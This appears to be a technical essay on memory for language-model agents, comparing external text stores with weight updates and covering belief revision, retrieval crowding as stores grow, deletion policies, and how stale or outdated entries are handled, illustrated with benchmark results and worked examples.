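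This result is weaker evidence against stores than it first appears, because all the notes either described particular puzzles or gave general advice. None recorded the steps that different puzzles share, even though the 400 public training puzzles can all be built from 160 basic operations, such as moving an object or filling cells. Lenton and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to what these systems stored. *ArcMemo* (2025) tested a store of more abstract concepts on the original version of the benchmark, starting from 160 human-written solutions, and the store raised a model's score on new puzzles.

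The training also depended on a stronger teacher. When the researchers tried to train Qwen on the outcomes of its own games, it won too few to learn from and soon stopped improving. In another attempt, they showed Qwen the teacher's move and trained it to play that way without seeing the move. Qwen often mistook the move for one it had already made, learned that mistake, and ended up worse than before training. The experiment shows that changed weights can hold a transferable skill, but Qwen got most of that skill from another model rather than from its own experience.

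### What a rational change of mind would be

Before comparing methods of changing a belief, it helps to know what the right change is. Hase and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that research on editing has no clear answer. They list 12 open problems, which concern how to define the task, what data to test it with, and whether language models have editable beliefs at all.

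Their standard is a rational Bayesian agent, meaning one that adjusts its confidence in proportion to the evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the museum has moved to Mill Lane. A visitor reports that it has. The agent expects such a report 80% of the time if the museum has moved and 5% of the time if it hasn't. Its new confidence should be

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

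Other beliefs should change too. If the agent thinks the café had an even chance of moving to Mill Lane with the museum, and wouldn't have moved there otherwise, it should now give the café a 32% chance of being there.

In a typical edit, by contrast, someone specifies "Mill Lane" as the new answer, and the method changes the weights until the model gives it. The edit doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is, and the instruction doesn't determine what the model should now answer about the café. Two agents who accept the same fact can rationally draw different conclusions from it if their other beliefs differ. A tester who marks one answer about the café as correct therefore assumes background beliefs that the model may not have. Hase and colleagues propose partly artificial test data for which researchers can calculate exactly what an ideal agent would believe.

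Their more basic doubt is whether a model has beliefs at all. A language model might be like an agent with its own views, a simulator that can imitate many agents, or a database. Correcting one record in a database doesn't commit anyone to revising the others. If the model is a simulator, it isn't clear whose belief the edit is supposed to change.

A store avoids some of this. It can keep the evidence instead of a conclusion. For instance, it can hold the entry "A visitor said on 3 May that the museum had moved" and keep a later report next to it. Nobody has to work out the consequences when saving the entry. If beliefs belong to the system as a whole, an explicit entry that guides its answers is a fairly clear example of a belief.

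But the problem of rational revision returns when the model reads the entry. Nothing guarantees that it will treat the visitor's report as 64% convincing, or that it will take the café into account. BeliefBank has a definite rule for revision, since its solver minimises a stated penalty. However, the solver has to mark every sentence true or false, so it would turn 0.64 into "true". It also counted overlapping evidence several times when it concluded that a rat was a cat. The store has the advantage that a designer can write down and inspect the standard of revision, but the designer still has to find a good one.

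### Keeping edits outside and deciding when they apply

An early hybrid, SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, keeps edits in a store but uses trained networks to apply them. It leaves the main model untouched and adds two small networks. The first, called a scope classifier, estimates whether a stored edit is relevant to the question. The second, called a counterfactual model, answers questions on the assumption that the edit is true. If x is the question, e is the best-matching edit and s is the classifier's estimate, then

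answer = g(x, e) if s(x, e) is at least 0.5, and f_θ(x) otherwise

Here g is the counterfactual model and f_θ is the frozen main model. Suppose the store contains "The museum is on Mill Lane". A question about how to get to the museum should go to g, and a question about its opening year should go to f_θ.

The paper relates SERAC to BeliefBank because both let people correct a model without changing its weights. Unlike BeliefBank, SERAC has a network trained to follow the entry. Ordinary models sometimes ignore retrieved text, and SERAC reduces this risk by training g only on examples in which the text is useful. Training both networks requires a large set of example edits, which *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* describes as SERAC's main drawback. The small network also has to answer every question within an edit's scope, even if the main model is much more capable.

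Later methods left out the extra answering network. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) describes EREN, which keeps the edits in a notebook and has the main model read the relevant ones. It also describes a method that begins the prompt by asking the model to imagine that the new fact is true. Both methods resemble today's agent stores, which rely on the main model to judge whether an entry applies.

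### Moving experience into the weights during "sleep"

Other hybrids store text only temporarily, before training it into the weights. MIT News describes SEAL, an MIT method that has a model write its own training material about new information and then updates the model's weights on that material. This resembles the improved fine-tuning of Lampinen and colleagues, except that SEAL also trains the model to write material it learns well from. Repeated updates can cause catastrophic forgetting.

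Google has tried to solve that problem with what it calls a sleep phase. Google Research described the work for a general audience in *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026), and *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The paper compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories.

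Their model contains a chain of blocks whose weights change at different speeds. Fast blocks pick up recent material and soon overwrite it, while slow blocks keep what they have for longer. Before a fast block changes, the system goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next, slower block. It then trains only these, so that the model with the coming changes behaves like the model before them.
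3. It applies the change to the fast block and clears the temporary additions there, which frees the space for new material.

In the second step, the old version of the model acts as a teacher for the new one. The teacher generates text, and the new version continues it from a random point. The new version gets one reward for matching the teacher's meaning and another for matching its wording. If the two continuations are each 20 tokens long and differ in five of them, the wording reward is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75, provided the difference is small enough to count. Old knowledge in the slow block is fairly safe because its existing weights stay frozen during this step, but the number of weights in use grows with every sleep. Designers can include the spare weights from the start and switch them on as needed, so the capacity is large but finite.

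In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. The system mixes in randomly chosen parts of the network to produce less predictable combinations. It then trains separate copies of the model on selected pieces of the material and rewards the pieces that improve their copies. Anthropic also uses the word "dreaming", but for a process that rewrites files without changing the weights.

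Behrouz and colleagues tested the first stage alone on versions of Llama with three and eight billion weights. On one task, sorting customers' messages into categories while new categories kept arriving, the system was more accurate than both a model that relied on its context and an older method that protects important weights from change. It also did better on long documents, and more levels of consolidation helped further. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026) reports that the full system handled up to about ten million tokens of context and lost almost nothing when it learned several unfamiliar languages in turn. These results on small models are promising, but they don't yet show that a large commercial model could run this process every night for a year without losing abilities or needing a new safety evaluation each time.

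*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more modest version, in which the model periodically goes over its recent context several times, condenses it into a special set of quickly changing weights, and then clears the context. Like writing pages between tasks, this moves work to a time when no user is waiting. The condensed memory is faster to use than pages, but nobody can read it.

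### Whether a store is enough

The case for relying on a store is that capable models use text well. If a model draws more conclusions from a passage in its context than from training on the same passage, then the knowledge is more useful as text than in the weights. *ArcMemo* and the single page of playing advice both show that text can improve performance on problems it doesn't mention. On this view, the model already has general ability from its original training. In a new job it lacks only local information, such as where the files are and which customers have special terms, and this is easy to write down.

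A store can also be kept when the model changes. An adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so a company that replaces its model every few months would have to train a new adapter each time. Stored text can move to the new model unchanged, and a better model may get more out of it. On *SKILLFLOW*, a benchmark of 166 tasks in which agents build up a library of written skills, the library raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 62.65% to 71.08%. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.6 points although it used the skills often, and two Qwen models did worse with the library. It is reasonable to expect gains like Opus's to become more common as models improve, but one benchmark can't establish that trend, and the tasks within each family followed the same workflow.

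Supporters of changing the weights can answer that reading is a skill a store can't supply. Qwen had programs and notes from a teacher that solved 98% of the puzzles, but they didn't help it with new ones. Some skills may also be too large to write down in a usable form. GLM's replies to Qwen's situations came to 21.3 million tokens, about 162 times what fitted into Qwen's context. Training compressed them into an adapter that was available on every move, with no search or extra reading. The page of advice summarized the main principles, but it delivered only about a third of the gain.

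They can add that a frozen model's limits don't change. If a model can't follow a certain kind of argument, an entry that depends on one won't help, however often the program retrieves it. Better models are less limited, but that is because someone has changed the weights.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the missing knowledge can be put into words that the model already understands. A price, a date format or the unit in a database column clearly can. A nine-billion-weight model seems to get only part of the skill for an unfamiliar kind of puzzle from text, and the experiments don't show how much more a far more capable model could get. Continual-ARC's trained learner was small because the researchers needed open weights and an affordable training run. A fairer comparison would give a frontier model a store of reusable building blocks, train a copy of it on the same experience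 without a stronger teacher, and test both on new puzzles.

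## Memory growth: more entries, harder retrieval

A larger memory store takes more work to maintain, can add text to every query, and makes the right entry harder to find, even though disk space is cheap and the model itself doesn't change. The retrieval problem is easy to overlook because a search over a crowded store takes about as long as before and still returns results, whether or not they include the right entry.

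### Storage and upkeep

Omri and colleagues measured how much storage ten memory systems used as one user's history grew from about 64,000 tokens to a million. Most stores grew roughly in proportion to the history. At a million tokens, they took up between 7 and 62 megabytes. For 100,000 users, that comes to between 0.7 and 6.2 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive, so disk space is rarely a good reason to delete anything.

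Upkeep costs far more. In the main test, each system built its store from five long chat histories, 1.8 million tokens in all, and then answered 300 questions. The same model, Qwen3-32B, did whatever reading and writing the system called for. Five of the results:

| System | What it keeps | Total time | Energy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Raw text with a keyword index | 16 minutes | 0.16 kWh | 47.0% |
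| HippoRAG v2 | Raw text plus a graph of facts | 44 minutes | 0.37 kWh | 44.3% |
| A-Mem | Linked notes that the model revises | 11.8 hours | 4.1 kWh | 42.7% |
| Mem0 | Short facts, updated as new ones arrive | 4.0 hours | 1.4 kWh | 32.0% |
| Letta | Text that the model files with its own commands | 14.4 hours | 4.3 kWh | 27.7% |

Building the store took more than 13 of Letta's 14 hours, while the keyword index took under a minute and needed no language model. The extra work did not improve results here, but Omri and colleagues warn against generalizing from that. Much of their wider benchmark rewards exact matches, which suit keyword search, and keyword search's lead shrinks or disappears on harder kinds of task. A more capable model might also manage a store better than Qwen3-32B did.

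In systems such as Letta and A-Mem, the model checks each new entry against those already in the store, so each addition tends to take more computation than the last. Suppose the model compares each new entry with 1% of the existing ones. Building a store of 1,000 entries then takes about 5,000 comparisons, and building one of 10,000 takes about 500,000, a hundred times as many. Letta's measured token use rose steeply once the history passed 256,000 tokens.

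The store can also fall behind new sessions if updates are slow. Omri and colleagues simulated a new session every five seconds. The keyword index saved a session in about a millisecond, but Mem0 and MIRIX took around ten seconds, and the slower systems took more than 100 seconds on some sessions. A system that falls behind must either make the user wait or answer without the latest session.

A developer can use a smaller, cheaper model to maintain the memory, but this doesn't always work. GraphRAG did about as well with a 1.7-billion-parameter model as with GPT-4o mini. MIRIX, which relies on correctly formatted commands, produced a useless store with the same small model.

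### Text read on each query

A program that always retrieves six entries gives the model about the same amount of text whether the store holds a hundred entries or a million, but one that loads the whole store gives it more text as the store grows. GPT-4.1 mini took about 38 seconds per question with a whole history of about 360,000 tokens in the context, while Mem0 took less than a tenth of a second. Precision can also decline as the context grows, so Anthropic's engineers advise developers to look for the smallest set of tokens likely to produce the result they want.

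An agent that browses its own files can put its effort into the files instead of the task. Anthropic gave Claude models a memory folder and had them play Pokémon Red, a role-playing game in which badges mark a player's progress. 机器之心 reports that after about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, while Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file, global.md, and had won four badges.

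Sonnet 3.7 saved nearly everything, with a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game state changed, and the model spent more and more of its steps on them. Around step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine, and took no actions in the game.

Fable 5 saved what the game would not show it again. It left out the player's money and position, which it could read off the screen, and kept routes, plans and rules for playing. The top-level file held its current goals, prepared plans for the gym battles and its own rules for using memory. One entry dates from a run of seven failed throws at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch. Fable 5 noted that after three failures it should change the timing of its button presses, because doing so had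 worked at once. (One catch is thin evidence for that rule, since chance plays a part in every throw.)

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model and might well have won more badges even with Sonnet's 413 files. The number of files also doesn't predict progress well by itself. In *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes an earlier Anthropic comparison at 14,000 steps. Sonnet 3.5 had only 31 files, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. Opus 4.6 had ten files and three badges. The 17 steps that Sonnet 3.7 spent on filing are more direct evidence that managing memory can slow play, because the model made no progress in the game during them.

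Memory may have displaced work in Continual-ARC too. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that one agent, hermes-agent, at its low effort setting, ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory on and 15.4 times with it off. When puzzles returned, the agent solved 52% of the 46 for which it loaded something that named the puzzle, and 81% of the other 129. It may have written more about puzzles that it found hard, so the difference in solve rates is weak evidence that the entries themselves did harm.

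### How irrelevant entries crowd out the right one

Suppose a program retrieves the six highest-scoring entries, and only one entry in the store answers the question. Each of the others has a 1-in-1,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one. With N other entries,

expected rivals = N × 0.001

A store of 1,000 produces about one rival, which leaves plenty of room for the right entry. A store of 10,000 produces about ten, enough to fill all six places. If the scores are independent, the program retrieves the right entry whenever five or fewer rivals beat it, which gives these chances:

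| Entries in the store | Expected rivals | Chance of retrieving the right entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 7% |

A developer who tested this system at 2,000 entries would see very few failures and have little warning of what happens at 10,000. At that size, retrieving 20 entries instead of six would bring the chance back above 99%, but at 20,000 entries it would be down to 47%. To keep the chance high, the program has to retrieve more entries as the store grows, which gives the model more to read on every query.

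Real entries are less uniform than this. A question that quotes a unique error code may have no rivals in a store of any size. A request for a satay recipe probably resembles many notes about cooking more closely than it resembles a note about a peanut allergy. If each other entry has a 1 in 100 chance of outranking the allergy note, a store of 1,000 is enough to put about ten entries above it. Growth also does more harm when the new entries resemble the old ones, as notes on a single project usually do. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is booking a flight and retrieves steps for booking a hotel. The wording is similar, but the steps don't work on the airline's site.

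Far fewer entries can cause crowding if the program doesn't use the query to choose among them. The Continual-ARC program that Lorica describes picked six entries before it received the puzzle, and it loaded the right rule only 26% of the time (40 of 154). Once memory held one rule for each of the 25 puzzles in the stream, six rules picked at random would include the right one 24% of the time, and somewhat more often earlier, when there were fewer rules. So the program probably did no better than random picking, which would succeed only 6% of the time with 100 puzzles.

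Lenton and colleagues also tested a program that needs no search. It stored the demonstrations for each puzzle under the puzzle's identifier and replayed them when that identifier came up again. Old entries in such a store don't get harder to find as it grows. On new versions of familiar puzzles, the program saved GLM-5.3 Flash 44% of its points. The notes GLM kept unprompted in the agent framework saved 12%, which is within the noise. Exact lookup is hard to beat when tasks come with identifiers, but users' requests usually don't have them.

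### Size caps and deletion

A size cap limits the number of entries that compete with the right one. With at most 1,000 entries, the program in the example would find the right entry 99.9% of the time, provided it had not been deleted. A cap therefore needs a rule for choosing what to delete. None of the systems that Omri and colleagues tested prunes its store by default, so a developer has to add that rule.

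The simplest rule is to delete the oldest entries, but this can remove facts that still matter, such as a peanut allergy recorded three years ago. Deleting entries that the program hasn't retrieved lately is more selective, but it can permanently remove useful entries that look unused only because the search keeps missing them. If the Continual-ARC program had deleted any rule that it failed to load on three returns in a row, then at a 26% success rate it would have deleted about 41% of the rules (0.74³) by their third return, regardless of quality.

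Wu and colleagues delete by results instead. Their system, ActiveMem, stores experience as lists of numbers arranged in a tree, which a small trained network uses to steer a frozen model. After each task it updates a usefulness score for the entries it used:

new score = (1 − β) × old score + β × latest result

With β at 0.2, an entry that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.64 after one failure (a result of 0) and to 0.51 after two. If the deletion threshold is 0.3, five failures in a row remove the entry. An entry that the system never uses keeps its score, so a rarely needed one is safer than under a rule based on disuse. However, a good entry used mainly in hard tasks will lose score when those tasks fail, even if it didn't cause the failures. With a small model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, ActiveMem succeeded 73.3% of the time, against 63.6% for the next-best method. That score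 also reflects the trained network and the tree, so it doesn't show how much the pruning helped.

Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a less encouraging direct comparison of replacement policies, from a test called TEPA in which the facts changed after the agents had stored them. An agent that only added entries and one that gave precedence to the latest entry both scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. The test concerns entries that have become false, so it offers little guidance on what to delete from a store that is merely too large. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving information than on discarding it.

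### Merging

Merging near-duplicates leaves more room for other entries in the retrieved results. If the system retrieves six entries and five are versions of the same note, only one place is left for other information. Merging can also keep the store smaller. At a million tokens of history, Mem0 took up about 12 megabytes, compared with 62 for HippoRAG v2, which keeps several views of the same text.

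Storing short facts instead of raw text can lose details, and merging lessons can introduce errors. Someone who tells an assistant about a delayed flight may later ask which airline it was, but a stored fact such as "the user's flight was late" doesn't include the airline. Mem0 scored 32%, against 47% for keyword search over raw text, which is consistent with these problems, although the two systems also search differently.

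Rewriting can even make a store larger. 机器之心 reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 KB into 68 linked pages totalling 203 KB. At about four characters per token, the originals were roughly 30,000 tokens, which the model could have read all at once. If the program searches both the pages and the originals, it has 318 KB to search instead of 115 KB.

### Layered indexes

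An index narrows the candidates at each step. If it has 100 lines, each pointing to a file of 100 entries, the model can reach any of 10,000 entries by reading the index and one file. Claude Code's 200-line index works similarly and takes up at most about 6,000 tokens.

ActiveMem follows only the closest match at each level of its tree, so one wrong choice near the top makes it miss everything under the right branch. If it chose the right branch 95% of the time, it would get through four levels without a mistake only 81% of the time. Some entries also belong in more than one place. A peanut allergy could go under health or food, and if it is filed under health, a model planning dinner may miss it by looking only under food.

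Because of the loading limit, if new notes push a line from 200th place to 201st, the line stays on disk but no longer reaches the model at the start of a session. A long index therefore needs regular trimming.

### Writing less

A model can also save less to begin with, as Fable 5 did, but it can't recover a detail it left out unless the program keeps the raw record.

Kumar's solution is to keep the whole record and let the agent search it. But theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found that searching old transcripts didn't help on software tasks when the agent had other context to work from. This surprised theahura, whose company had built a product around saved transcripts. Automatically mining the transcripts for better context didn't help much either, unless a person was involved. Both findings may be right, because the code in a software project already contains the results of earlier sessions,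 whereas many memory benchmarks test recall of conversations whose details exist only in the log.

Since disk space is cheap, a program can also keep the raw record out of the ordinary search and have the model open it only when the short notes don't contain the answer. The record then adds no competing entries to that search, and deleting a note doesn't destroy the information behind it. But the model must detect that the notes are missing something before it opens the record.

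## Stale entries: facts that stop being true

Suppose an assistant saves the entry "The user lives in Leeds" in March 2025, and the user moves to Oslo in September 2026. The entry is now stale, meaning it was true when the assistant saved it but no longer is. Checking it against the original conversation would not reveal the problem, because the conversation supports the entry.

An entry can also be false from the start, for example, if the user's sister lives in Leeds and the model misread the message as saying that the user does. The stale entry and the false one both give the wrong city today, but they need different repairs. The stale entry still correctly records where the user lived last year, and conclusions the model drew from it before the move were sound at the time. The false entry is wrong for every date, so conclusions drawn from it never had any support.

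### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians have a theory of such repairs, called belief change. Its standard version is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it. AGM also sets conditions, called postulates, for a rational revision. In plain words, the core ones are:

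- The agent believes the new statement afterwards.
- If the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps all of them and adds only what follows from the combination.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- Wording makes no difference, so two equivalent statements lead to the same result.

People often break these rules, but *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) points out that such cases simply count as irrational under the theory.

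The postulates don't determine which old belief to give up. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. This person must give up at least one of the old beliefs, even though nothing in the world has changed, because the mistake was there from the start.

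Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, proposed a separate operation, called update, for when the world changes. They held that the AGM postulates suit new information about a static world, as *Updates in Answer Set Programming* explains. Suppose an assistant knows that the user owns either a car or a bicycle, but not both. If it learns that the user has had a bicycle all along, it should conclude that the user has no car. If it learns instead that the user bought a bicycle today, it can't conclude anything about the car, because the user may have already had one and now have both.

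AGM gets the second case wrong. The new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, so the agent must keep "not both" and conclude that there is no car. An update instead takes each situation that was possible before the purchase and changes it as little as the news requires. The agent then believes that there is either a bicycle alone or both a bicycle and a car. *A Knowledge Based Framework for Belief Change Part II* (1994) objects that this kind of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

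BeliefBank needed only revision, the correction of mistaken beliefs, because facts such as "a poodle is a dog" don't change. An agent that works for a person must also record changes, and it may not be able to tell from a message whether a stored fact has changed or was always wrong. If the program has stored Leeds as the user's home and the user says "I live in Oslo", the user may have moved or may be correcting a misunderstanding. The program should keep Leeds as history in the first case and withdraw it for every date in the second.

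Following AGM exactly is also impractical for a large store, because the computation becomes intractable in the worst case. But at least one agent memory, Kumiho, implements AGM-style revision, according to *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026).

### Why search returns the old version

When someone asks "Where does the user live?", a keyword search gives "The user lives in Leeds" and "The user lives in Oslo" the same score because both share the same words with the question. A search by meaning scores them almost equally. Neither score depends on whether the entry is still true.

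The wording of a question can favour the old entry. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 test cases in which a later remark makes an earlier fact false without saying so. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. When the question asked directly about the old fact, LightMem, a memory system, ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time and the new evidence first 5.2% of the time. When the question mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, the figures were 25.5% and 20.2%.

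A model can still give the outdated version of a fact when the current version is retrieved alongside it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using 74 questions about invented facts that had changed. With each question, the model received four numbered statements, including the latest version of the fact, and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the other three statements were unrelated, two Qwen models answered every question correctly. After the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors gave the outdated value.

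The size of this effect may not carry over to ordinary memories. The outdated values often matched real-world knowledge, and the updates contradicted it. In one case the statements first attributed *The Marriage of Figaro* to Beaumarchais, who did write the play, and later to Thomas Kyd. The models' weights therefore biased them toward the old answer, which would not happen with a user's move from Leeds to Oslo.

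### Four policies for one move

Suppose the store also contains three entries that the model worked out from the Leeds address: the user is on UK time, the nearest dentist is on Park Row, and the commute takes 25 minutes by bus. A fifth entry records a peanut allergy. The user now reports the move to Oslo. A designer could choose among four policies, which leave the store with different answers:

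| Policy | Current city | Time zone, dentist and commute | City in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append everything | Leeds and Oslo | Leeds versions | Leeds and Oslo |
| Latest version wins | Oslo | Leeds versions | Lost |
| Validity periods | Oslo | Leeds versions | Leeds |
| Recorded dependencies | Oslo | Withdrawn | Leeds, if the program keeps withdrawn entries |

Appending is the simplest policy, but it leaves the model to choose between the two cities on every query.

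Under the second policy, the program replaces the old entry, so it needs a key that identifies what an entry is about, such as "user, home city". A message like "I've just signed a lease in Oslo" might be stored under a different key and replace nothing. The most recently stored entry may also describe an earlier time, for instance if the agent reads an old email after the user has moved.

Replacing an outdated entry also destroys the record of what used to be true. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared ways of handling 100 such changes. A system in which a model rewrote outdated entries in place answered 42% of questions about the past correctly. The PACMI system, which kept the old entries and labelled them, answered all of the questions correctly.

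Validity periods avoid that loss. The program closes the old entry ("lives in Leeds, March 2025 to 1 September 2026") and opens a new one. *Deep Research* (2025) reports that Zep, a memory system that stores facts as a graph, similarly gives an outdated entry an end date instead of deleting it.

*Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends recording the date a fact changed separately from the date the store was updated. Suppose a user moved from Leeds on 1 September but didn't tell the assistant until the 20th. If the assistant sent a parcel to the Leeds address on the 10th, the two dates show that it had not yet been told about the move.

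None of these three policies corrects the entries for the time zone, the dentist or the commute. "The user lives in Oslo" doesn't contradict "The commute takes 25 minutes", so the program doesn't replace the commute entry or give it an end date. A user who asks when to leave for work may still get an answer based on the bus in Leeds.

### Withdrawing what rested on the old address

The fourth policy is older than language models. Doyle (1979), in *A Truth Maintenance System*, described a program that records the reasons for each belief and uses them to revise its beliefs when an assumption fails. A reason, called a justification, lists the statements that must have support and, if necessary, statements that must not. The time zone might have this one:

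"lives in Leeds" is IN, and "is travelling" is OUT → "is on UK time" is IN

IN means that a statement currently has support. OUT means that it has none, which is different from being false. A statement is IN if at least one of its justifications holds. When something changes, the program relabels the statements affected, roughly as *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* sets out:

1. It collects every statement that rests on the changed one, directly or through others.
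2. For each of these, it looks for a justification that holds and does not lead back to the statement itself.
3. It labels the statement IN if it finds one and OUT if it doesn't, then passes any change on to the statements that rest on it.
4. If the result contains a contradiction, it traces the conflict back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them.

After the move, "lives in Leeds" goes OUT. The time zone and the dentist lose their only justification, so they go OUT too. The commute depends on both the home address and the office address, so it goes OUT if either does. A reminder to phone the user before 5 p.m. UK time would also go OUT, because it depends on the time zone. The allergy stays IN. If the time zone had a second justification, such as an employer who requires UK hours, it would stay IN as well.

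Step 2 bans circular support so that two outdated entries can't each be the reason for keeping the other. Without the ban, the program might keep the entry that the user is on UK time because the user takes calls at 9 a.m. UK time, and keep the entry about the calls because the user is on UK time.

Keeping the justifications also makes a withdrawal reversible. If the user moves back to Leeds, the address is marked IN again, and the entries that depended on it return without any new reasoning. Doyle later noted that the method applies to more than beliefs, since it needs only a record of which information the program computed from which.

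According to *MemShift* (2026), de Kleer proposed a version in 1986 that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. The commute would have the label {home in Leeds, current office}. To find out what holds under given assumptions, the program checks which labels they satisfy, without relabelling anything. It can therefore keep several scenarios side by side, which would help while the user is still deciding whether to move. But the labels can grow very large, since 20 assumptions can form about a million different sets.

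### When outdated entries are worse than no memory

Outdated entries can do enough harm to make a store worse than none. The TEPA scores that Bronsdon reported come from an experiment by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*. They simulated 50 streams of 160 tasks in which an agent had to choose the right tool. The store held tools that had worked before on the same type of task. Partway through, the correct tools changed without any announcement. Simple fixed programs took the place of a language model, so that differences in the scores came from the memory alone. These are the success rates during the 40 tasks after a full reversal:

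| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Append everything | 0.210 |
| Latest version wins | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Erase everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| Erase everything at the moment of the change | 0.812 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Latest-wins failed because it saved a tool only after a success. When the rules changed, the agent used the saved tool and failed, so the old entry remained the latest one and the agent used it again on the next task. An agent without memory sometimes picked a tool that worked. A real language model might abandon a tool after several failures in a row, so the problem may be less severe in practice.

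TEPA also learns from failures. It counts how often the evidence has supported an entry (s) and how often it has contradicted it (f), and estimates the chance that the entry still holds:

q = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

Once an entry has at least five observations, the program moves it to an archive if q falls below 0.3. An entry with ten successes would need 25 failures to reach that point. A second test reacts faster, retiring an entry when its recent success rate falls below 0.34 over at least three outcomes. If the program looks at only the last three outcomes, two failures are enough. Ordinary searches don't include the archive, but the program can restore an entry from it if the old rules return.

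When Zhou and colleagues removed the retirement step, TEPA's score fell to 0.211, so the step was essential. But it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a version that erased the store at exactly the right moment, removing every outdated entry, scored only 0.812. The rest of TEPA's advantage may come from the way it builds up new entries.

Latest-wins did much better when it received the new facts directly. On questions about changing facts, it and TEPA both scored 0.890, while appending scored 0.583. Replacement is therefore a reasonable policy when users announce changes, such as a new address, but a poor one when the agent must discover them from its own failures.

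TEPA's score after the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777 when one key in five was wrong. On a history of 262,000 tokens, it answered none of the test questions correctly, while the append-only store answered 35% correctly.

In another test, users' preferences reversed, and the current session already contained the new ones. After the reversal, adding entries without retiring old ones scored 0.138, using no memory scored 0.837, and a version of TEPA that tries out entries before using them scored 0.872. Over the whole test, that version of TEPA did no better than using no memory, so retiring entries prevented harm from stale ones but gave no further benefit.

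Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition under which an append-only store is worse than none:

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the probability that retrieval returns an outdated entry, η is the probability that the model then follows it, and b is the benefit of the entries that are still true. If retrieval returns an outdated entry on 80% of queries and the model follows it half the time, the model makes 40 errors per 100 queries. The entries that are still true would have to add more than 40 correct answers in those 100 queries to make the store worthwhile.

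Mishra and Mishra tested language models on tasks like the refunds described earlier, adding outdated records to the store and measuring the drop in success rate. With 30% corruption, the success rate fell by 0.25 for a hybrid that combined a list of facts, which the program overwrites, with a similarity search over past sessions. This was the only result that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.030), and it comes from a small pilot in customer support.

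The hybrid also did worse than the fact list alone when facts changed as a normal part of the tasks, because the search retrieved old values that the list had dropped. Across three models and three kinds of task, similarity search alone succeeded between 30% and 95% of the time on changed facts. A summary that the model rewrote after every session succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time, because each rewrite tended to keep only the latest value. These tests covered only the changed facts themselves, not anything that followed from them.

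### Finding out what depends on what

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested whether recorded dependencies help with such consequences. Their simulated agents published items such as software libraries, which had to pass a check first. A library might depend on a model, and the model on a signing key. Many sessions later, the user said that the key had been revoked but didn't mention the library. The agent could run a new check or rely on its memory.

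Agents using a store of separate facts published 62% of the items with a failure further up the chain. Every record behind those decisions had been true when the program wrote it. Agents that could read the whole store at once still published 25% of these items.

The Tether system saves each passed check with the exact versions it depends on. Before the agent reads a record, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If any supporting item has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the check as unsettled and can repeat it. Tether published 0.3% of the faulty items and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Discarding all passed checks after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether.

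Those results hold only when the dependency and the check appear in the same session, where the model can easily connect them. When they appeared in separate sessions, Tether published 9.4% to 22.1% of the faulty items. This matters for the commute example because a user may mention the office in May and the bus in July.

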